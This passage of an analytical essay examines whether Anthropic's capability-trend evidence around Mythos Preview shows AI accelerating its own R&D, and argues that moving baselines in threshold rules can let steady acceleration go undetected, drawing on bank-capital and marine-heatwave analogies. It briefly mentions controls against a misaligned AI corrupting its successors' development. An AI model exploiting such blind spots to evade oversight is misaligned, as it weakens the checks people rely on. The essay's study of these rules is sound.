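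| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card | Line through Opus 4.6, 13.6 points a year | 5.8 points above the line | 5 months |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, scores read off the graph | 15.7 points a year | 8 points in two months | 4 months |
| Todd, on Anthropic's index | Anthropic's earlier trend | Six months of progress in two | 4 months |
| Outside conversions to the public index | Industry trend | Roughly on trend | About zero |
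| Epoch AI, cybersecurity only | Cybersecurity trend since early 2025 | Above trend | 7 months (3 to 13) |

The ratios of 4.3 and 2.66 both correspond to a lead of about seven months, because the first applies to two months and the second to more than four. On Anthropic's index, every calculation gives a lead of between four and seven months. Mythos Preview had therefore covered between a third and three fifths of the extra baseline year that Anthropic's threshold represents.

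### What a break can and cannot rule out

Anthropic treats the slope as a "rule-out measure" for its AI R&D threshold. The company reasons that if progress has not sped up, AI has not sped it up. Any speedup would still need an explanation, because more staff or more computing power could also cause it.

That caution about breaks is justified, but the claim about missing breaks is less certain. AI may be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the situation that led Anthropic to revise its threshold in July. If AI doubled the pace while everything else slowed by 30%, the slope ratio would be 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A test based on a handful of models could easily miss a change of that size.

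Such a slowdown is plausible. Todd reports that the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. If that reflects a shortage, researchers would have had less computing power for experiments than they expected, and AI assistance might have made up for some of the loss. A flat trend is good evidence against a fivefold acceleration, because few realistic slowdowns could offset one. It is much weaker evidence against a twofold acceleration.

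The revised rule doesn't count such offsetting contributions, so if a sensitive enough test finds no break in the trend, observed progress has not met the speed condition.

### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

Anthropic found a bend in the trend and gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. Only one, its account of where the gains came from, directly addresses the cause of the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the identifiable advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

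The timing makes this plausible. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, only 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6. Staff must therefore have done much of the research with older models, although they may have had Opus 4.6 before the public did. But interviews are better at establishing who had an idea than at measuring many small time savings. A researcher may rightly claim an advance as their own and still have tested it sooner because an assistant wrote the code. Anthropic admits that this evidence is its most direct but also the hardest to substantiate in public, since the details would reveal its research. It gave more detail to external reviewers.

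Anthropic also points out that the slope measures past progress, so it reflects help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the company had crossed its threshold, which concerned the pace of progress, not how much its newest model contributed. If Opus 4.5 had doubled the pace, that should have counted. Anterola and colleagues expect the rate of progress to be higher from the next models onward, because those models will have Mythos Preview's help.

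### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic thinks this less than doubles overall progress, since computing power remains a limit. It estimates that doubling progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

These numbers imply a simple relation between productivity and progress. Suppose that

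progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

where ε measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain doubles progress, ε is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a much higher estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75, which implies an ε of 0.40. With that value, a 5.6-fold gain in productivity would be enough for a doubling.

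| Gain in productivity | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.19 | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 5.6-fold | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 40-fold | 2.0 | 4.4 |

If the fourfold estimate is right, the choice of ε therefore determines whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or close to it. But the estimate may well be too high, because it came from an informal Slack poll in which 130 self-selected respondents picked from a list of options. According to Todd, Greenblatt puts the true gain at about 1.6-fold, and an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

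Anthropic's denial holds up even with the higher ε. Todd reports that in February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. That would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, but the measured slope ratios were 1.86 to 4.3. To produce even the lowest ratio, AI would have had to raise productivity to about 4.7 times its level in the baseline period. AI may have contributed to the jump, but it probably did not cause most of it.

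Model size is a more likely cause. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's position above the trend to its ability to use its extra size. A company can make such a jump once by moving to a larger class of model, but repeating the jump requires another large increase in computing power. This explanation fits with Anthropic's claim that humans made the advances, since its researchers may have found a way to train a larger model well.

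### Claims that shrank and the final judgement

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias in this check, since it looked only at claims of success and could not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

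Anthropic based its decision mainly on daily experience with the model, and less on the slope. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and conceded that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

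### The models that followed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that it was a clear improvement on Opus 4.6 but weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend line through Opus 4.6, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend and within the error bars.

This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research, though some readers took it as proof. Staff had had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for only 51 days when Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for it to affect the result. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, Opus 4.7 might even have fallen below the line without them.

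The later system cards kept the trend before Mythos Preview as the normal one, but did not always draw a new line:

| Model | Release in 2026 | AECI result | Trend used as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 points above the line | Line through Opus 4.6, 13.6 points a year |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5, on trend | No new line; slope ratios from the Mythos Preview card |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3, above trend | Line before Mythos Preview, as drawn in the Opus 5 card |
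| Opus 5 | July | 162.1, above trend | Line before Mythos Preview |

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for previous launches. On this smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3, almost three points less than on the original graph. Its lead over Opus 4.7, which scored 154.1, was 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 points implied by the Opus 4.7 card.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on evaluations related to autonomy. It said that Sonnet 5, a smaller model released on 30 June, did not advance the company's frontier.

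Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* placed it on a newer Mythos trend line instead of the lower, long-term one. Anthropic was more cautious and did not interpret the result as a further change of slope. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April, 5.8 points above the old trend. By late July, the old line would have reached about 159, and a parallel line through Mythos Preview would have reached 165. Anthropic's 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3 and includes both values, so the Opus 5 score is not enough to determine which line Anthropic's models were following.

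Opus 5's AECI score counts against a lasting increase in slope. At the two rates Anthropic published for the period after the break, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, the AECI would have risen by about 8 and almost 20 points respectively between Mythos Preview and Opus 5. It actually rose by about one point, compared with the four expected on the old trend. Anthropic re-estimates its scores over time, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a pace near either rate would have been hard to miss.

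Opus 5 is also advanced by one definition and slow by another. It was above the trend line, but its gain over Mythos Preview was only about 4 points a year, a quarter of Anterola and colleagues' baseline. Anthropic excluded it from the slope calculation because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be statistically meaningful. Epoch AI counts even tiny increases as records. Under that rule, Opus 5 would have lowered the slope after the break.

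Through July, Anthropic's released models looked more like one large step than a lasting acceleration. Later results are harder to explain as a single step. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the public index in November, 11.5 points above Fable 5's score in June. That is about 28 points a year, twice the frontier's usual pace, although the two scores come from different editions of the index. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress, including unreleased models, had roughly doubled.

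## Whether a rising baseline makes faster progress look normal

Claude Opus 5 was above Anthropic's old trend, but thezvi placed it on a newer line that starts with Mythos Preview, where it looked ordinary. A rule with a moving baseline makes the same switch to a newer trend at every update. Recent acceleration becomes part of the normal rate, so progress has to speed up again before it counts as abnormal.

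### The argument

The case against a moving baseline has four steps:

1. Auditors re-estimate the normal rate from recent data.
2. The rule applies only when the current rate reaches some multiple of that normal rate.
3. The danger depends on how fast AI is improving or how capable it has become, whatever the last few years were like.
4. Progress can therefore speed up steadily until it is dangerous without ever triggering the rule.

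Anyone can check the first two steps by reading the rule. The claim that danger depends on absolute speed needs more argument. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a self-described rough research note, gives some practical reasons to believe it. The faster a company's models improve, the more often it has to repeat its safety tests, and the more quickly outside overseers have to reach decisions. The company also has less time to search new models for dangers that nobody is testing for, and employees have less time to speak up if it breaks its own policy. A fast previous year makes none of this easier, unless the company and its overseers used that year to speed up their own work.

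The argument doesn't apply to every existing rule. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" have no dates, so an auditor could take them to mean the last few years. Anthropic's policy is harder to classify. The fastest pace the company has observed enters the baseline only if AI did not contribute significantly to it, which should keep AI-driven acceleration out. But if AI's contribution grew a little each year and the company judged each increase insignificant, the baseline would rise too.

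Anterola and colleagues justify the fixed period in their harmonized rule by arguing that if progress keeps accelerating, the slope of a moving trend rises too, so auditors may never observe a break despite a large cumulative increase in speed. They don't work out when this happens, but the calculation is short.

### Why the ratio stops rising

Let r be this year's rate of progress, and suppose that each year's rate is g times the rate of the year before. Last year's rate was then r/g, the one before it r/g², and so on. A moving baseline that averages the previous W years is

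baseline = r × (g⁻¹ + g⁻² + … + g⁻ᵂ) / W

and dividing r by this baseline gives

ratio = W / (g⁻¹ + g⁻² + … + g⁻ᵂ)

The rate r cancels out, so progress at 20 points a year gives the same ratio as progress at 2,000 points a year if g and W are the same.

With g = 1.4 and W = 3, the sum in the denominator is 0.714 + 0.510 + 0.364 = 1.589, so the ratio is 3 / 1.589, or about 1.89. The table starts from a steady pace of 10 points a year and adds 40% annual growth from year 1.

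| Year | Rate, points per year | Moving baseline (previous three years) | Ratio to moving baseline | Ratio to fixed baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 11.3 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 14.5 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 1.89 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 28.5 | 1.89 | 5.38 |

From year 3 onwards, progress stays at 1.89 times the moving baseline, so it never reaches a twofold threshold, even though progress in year 5 is 5.4 times as fast as at the start. With the fixed baseline, progress crosses that threshold in year 3. Under the moving baseline, "twice the normal rate" means 20 points a year at first and 57 in year 5.

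The next table shows how fast the rate of progress would have to grow each year to ever reach a threshold. Slower growth can continue indefinitely without reaching it.

| Length of moving baseline | Annual growth needed for a twofold threshold | Annual growth needed for a fivefold threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 400% |
| 3 years | 45% | 157% |
| 5 years | 29% | 97% |
| 10 years | 15% | 49% |

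A longer baseline makes the rule stricter, because older and slower years pull the average down. But with a threshold of five and a three-year baseline, the pace could grow 2.5-fold every year without ever triggering the rule, even though progress would be almost 16 times as fast after three years.

These growth rates are assumptions. Frontier progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and has stayed near that pace since, so the index doesn't yet show several years of compounding acceleration.

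If the rate of progress rises by a fixed 5 points every year, from 10 to 15 to 20 and so on, its ratio to a three-year moving baseline peaks at 1.7 in year 2 and never reaches the twofold threshold. By year 10, progress is six times as fast as at the start, but the ratio has fallen to 1.2. If the rate instead triples in year 1 and stays there, the ratio is 3.0 in the first year, 1.8 in the second, 1.3 in the third and 1.0 in the fourth. The company would meet the threshold for only one year, even though its progress had not slowed down.

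In runaway progress, the growth factor itself rises. Suppose the rate of progress grows by 10% in year 1, 20% in year 2, 30% in year 3 and so on. The ratio to the fixed baseline reaches two in year 4, and the ratio to the moving baseline reaches two in year 6, when progress is 5.8 times as fast as at the start. A moving baseline therefore delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it. This makes the argument weaker than it first appears, although a two-year delay could still be very harmful.

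A ratio that stays below the threshold can also be informative to an auditor. If the three-year ratio stays near 1.89, the pace is compounding at about 40% a year. A rule could therefore also apply once the ratio has been above 1.5 for three years in a row. It would then apply in year 4 to the path with 40% growth, but still not to the path that gains 5 points every year, where the ratio is above 1.5 for only two years.

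### Credit booms and bank capital

Bank supervisors have worked with a moving trend since Basel III, the international rules on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The rules let supervisors require banks to hold extra capital during lending booms to absorb later losses. Supervisors use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide, which is a country's ratio of credit to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. Under the guidance, they should raise the capital buffer once the gap exceeds two percentage points.

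A statistical filter re-estimates the trend from the data available at each date. According to Karagedikli and Rummel (2020), it uses up to 40 quarters (ten years) of past data and gives old observations a lot of weight. A long boom therefore raises the trend that supervisors compare it with.

Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, found that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over the last 16 quarters. So it mostly measures how much credit has grown in four years, and is a poor measure of whether credit is high. The invented country below has two booms with a plateau and a decline between them.

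| Year | Credit, % of GDP | Change over four years, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | +20 |
| 8 | 140 | +20 |
| 12 | 140 | 0 |
| 16 | 120 | −20 |
| 18 | 130 | 0 |
| 20 | 140 | +20 |

In year 12 credit is still at its peak, but the four-year change is zero, so a supervisor who relied on it would have no reason to act. Both booms add 5 percentage points a year, but the four-year change passes the two-point mark after about five months in the first boom and about 26 months in the second, which starts in year 16. The second takes longer because the four-year change still compares credit with years when it was high.

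European supervisors have faced a similar problem. Baba, Dell'Erba and colleagues (2020), writing for the International Monetary Fund, found that in a number of European countries the gap implied, implausibly, that credit should return to its level at the peak of the boom. The moving trend produced large negative gaps, which might lead to fewer and later alarms and so delay action against the next boom.

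Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend the measure in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accept that many criticisms have merit, but argue that some are based on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose, and that the gap has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. An indicator can have a good average record and still do badly after a long boom, so the two findings are compatible. Supervisors also use the gap alongside other information, which limits the damage when it is wrong. A rule requiring a pause at a stated ratio leaves less room to correct an error.

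The comparison with AI has limits. The Basel gap compares levels, so high credit looks normal once lending stops growing, whereas a rule about AI progress compares rates and treats fast progress as normal once it stops accelerating. Economists can also test the Basel gap against dozens of past banking crises, but there is no such record of past AI accelerations and their consequences to guide the choice of baseline.

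### Marine heatwaves

Ocean scientists have argued openly about baselines. They usually define a marine heatwave as a period of at least five days in which the sea is warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. Because the oceans are warming, the number of heatwaves they count depends heavily on which years they use to calculate the percentile.

*Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea* (Rosselló, Pascual and Combes, 2023) applied both methods to the same satellite data for 2002–2021. The fixed baseline was 1982–2001, and the moving baseline was the 20 years before each year studied.

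| | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave days per year | 89.0 | 43.1 |
| Trend | Up 5.22 days each year | No significant trend |
| Average length of a heatwave | 18.2 days | 13.0 days |
| Summer heatwave of 2003 | Five later years had more heatwave days | Largest by every measure |

With the fixed baseline, 90% of climate models predict at least 189 heatwave days a year by 2050 even if emissions fall quickly, and at least 239 if they keep rising. With the moving baseline, the number of heatwave days stays roughly constant.

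The moving baseline did not completely hide the warming. By definition, temperatures should exceed the 90th percentile on 10% of days, but they did so on 18%, because each year was warmer than the 20 before it. As with the constant ratio of 1.89, the baseline lags behind, so the measure stays above normal but doesn't climb. *Baseline matters*, by Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, simulated accelerating warming and found that the share of days above a moving threshold rose only from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100, so this measure missed most of the change in the simulated ocean.

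Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, argued for a moving baseline. Measured against a fixed baseline, the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021, and much of the ocean is heading for a "perpetual heatwave". They worry that the word "extreme" will lose its meaning and that the public will become desensitised. A fixed baseline also makes it harder to tell short heatwaves from lasting warming, which matters to fishers. They might stop fishing for a few weeks during a short heatwave but need new grounds, permits and gear if the water is warming for good. Amaya and colleagues would reserve "marine heatwave" for short events and call the combined effect of heatwaves and long-term warming "total heat exposure".

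A reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, objected that a moving baseline could give the false impression that extremes and their effects will remain almost unchanged. The biological record supports this objection. Smith and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from both sides of the dispute, report that mass deaths of marine animals and fishery closures have become more common. Heatwave counts have also risen when measured against a fixed baseline, but not when long-term warming is removed.

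Smith and colleagues think the choice of baseline depends mainly on how quickly the affected species can adapt. A fixed baseline suits long-lived species that adapt slowly, and a moving one suits species with short generations. When the speed of adaptation is unknown, they consider a fixed baseline more cautious.

The same reasoning applies to AI, with safety testers, regulators and security teams in place of the species. If they could double their speed whenever AI progress doubled, last year's pace would be a fair baseline. Some of their work may well speed up, since they can use AI too. But passing laws and training inspectors will probably be harder to speed up, which is a reason to prefer the fixed baseline until there is evidence that these groups are adapting faster.

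### Objections to a fixed baseline

With a fixed baseline, a twofold threshold would be met every year if the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed at that level. If meeting the threshold triggers a pause, the rule becomes a ban that its drafters never openly proposed. If it triggers a review, companies and officials may come to treat the review as a formality, a concern similar to the one Amaya and colleagues raise about heatwave warnings.

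But a permanent alarm is correct if the danger is permanent, and it needn't mean a permanent pause. Davidson would have a company pause only until it has suitable protections. These include security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models, controls that prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors, and approval of major decisions by an outside body. After that, the company could resume development, but it would have ongoing duties while the alarm lasted.

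The rule can also have higher levels. Ocean scientists use more severe heatwave categories that stay rare even when the lowest one applies almost all the time. The American coral-monitoring programme recently added three alert levels for unprecedented heat. An AI rule could impose further duties when progress reaches two, four and eight times the fixed baseline. If progress sped up by 40% a year, the three levels would start to apply in years 3, 5 and 7.

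A second complaint about a fixed baseline is that a company could exceed it by buying more computing power, which may have nothing to do with a feedback loop. Davidson therefore measures only software progress, meaning reductions in the training compute needed for a given capability and improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The warning sign is progress within 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020–23 pace. A company that had been halving its compute needs every year would have to cut them eightfold in 18 months to trigger the warning.

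That is 1.5 baseline years of excess progress, compared with one under Anthropic's threshold. Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky stretch would be less likely to trigger the rule. If AI is highly likely to have caused the acceleration, one year of progress in six months is enough.

Davidson also explains why software deserves stricter treatment than hardware. Companies have to wait for new chips and raise money to buy them, and rivals can roughly observe how much computing power each company has. Fast software progress avoids that delay and isn't visible to rivals. However, Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress adds to other risks whatever its cause. If companies make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, Davidson would have them pause, at least temporarily, while they investigate whether AI was responsible and whether the pace will slow again.

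A rule meant to detect a new feedback loop also needs a recent baseline. Progress is already almost twice as fast as it was before April 2024, largely for reasons that predate automated research. If the rule used that earlier pace as its baseline and had a twofold threshold, a further increase of about 5% could trigger it, although little would have changed.

This is a good argument for using a recent baseline to look for causes, but a weaker one for using a moving baseline, because a rule adopted in 2026 could simply keep 2025 as its baseline. A moving baseline is also least useful when a feedback loop strengthens gradually, which is the case Davidson's speed measurement is designed for. He adds a separate test of whether AI can carry out research tasks on its own to guard against a sudden acceleration.

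### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the first year in which each of four rules applies to each of four invented paths, all of which start from a steady 10 points a year.

| Rule | Rate grows 40% every year | Rate rises 5 points every year | Rate triples once | Rate rises 20% once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a three-year moving baseline | Never | Never | Year 1 only | Never |
| Twice a fixed baseline | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 1 | Never |
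| Three baseline years of cumulative excess progress | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 15 |
| Absolute limit of 40 points a year | Year 5 | Year 6 | Never | Never |

**Paired baselines.** On these paths, the moving baseline never triggers the rule before the fixed one does. It becomes useful once the fixed baseline triggers the rule permanently. If the rate tripled in year 1 and again in year 10, the ratio to the fixed baseline would stay above two throughout, while the ratio to the moving baseline would show when each change happened. The World Meteorological Organization recommends a similar pairing for climate data, with a reference period that moves forward every ten years and a fixed one, 1961–1990, for long-term comparisons. For AI, the ratio to the fixed baseline could determine which safeguards a company keeps in place, and the ratio to the moving baseline could prompt an investigation.

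**A cap on cumulative excess progress** counts every year of faster progress, so a company can't escape it by accelerating slowly. But small errors accumulate too. In the last column, a company that is only 20% faster than before reaches the cap after 15 years. The same would happen if the company's true rate had always been 12 and the auditor had set the baseline at 10. The rule also has to specify what happens after a company reaches the cap. Resetting the count to zero and adopting the current pace as normal would bring back the moving baseline in larger steps.

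A regulator could keep the right to raise the baseline but have to justify each increase publicly. This would work best if each explanation covered the whole increase since the rule began, because each annual step may look reasonable beside the one before. On the path with 40% growth, the moving baseline rises from 10 to 28.5 points in five years. Smith and colleagues describe the same risk in conservation as "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people accept a deteriorating environment as normal. A published timetable for updates would also help, since nobody could then choose a convenient moment to make one.

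The regulator would also need a standard for a good justification. Smith and colleagues describe an "adaptation-adjusted" baseline, which rises only as fast as a species is likely to adapt. By analogy, the permitted pace of AI progress could rise when overseers show that they have become faster, but not just because AI progress has sped up. For example, if evaluators cut the time for a full safety assessment from eight weeks to four, that would be some evidence for a higher limit.

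### Absolute speed limits and the pacing proposals

An absolute speed limit of 40 points a year is arithmetically the same as a limit of four times a fixed baseline of 10. But setting the limit as a multiple of past progress means assuming that history is a guide to safety, while an absolute limit should be based on the pace a company and its overseers can handle.

Davidson proposes a limit of this second type. A company would assess how fast it could improve its models safely with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. The promise would also reassure competitors, who might otherwise rush because they feared the company would suddenly pull ahead. Davidson gives no number for the limit and considers it a somewhat lower priority than security, alignment and outside oversight.

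He also allows a company to exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or to adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Without outside approval, a company that raised its limit this way every year would effectively have a moving baseline.

Other pacing proposals are less specific. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter that IFP responded to, gives no rate or baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" among his proposals, but gives no number or reference period.

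The word "unchecked" suggests a limit based on oversight rather than past rates of progress. According to The Indian Express, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had done so. A rising baseline could not weaken this limit, because it doesn't depend on a normal rate of progress. It would depend on what evaluators accept as an adequate check, and commercial pressure could lower that standard too.
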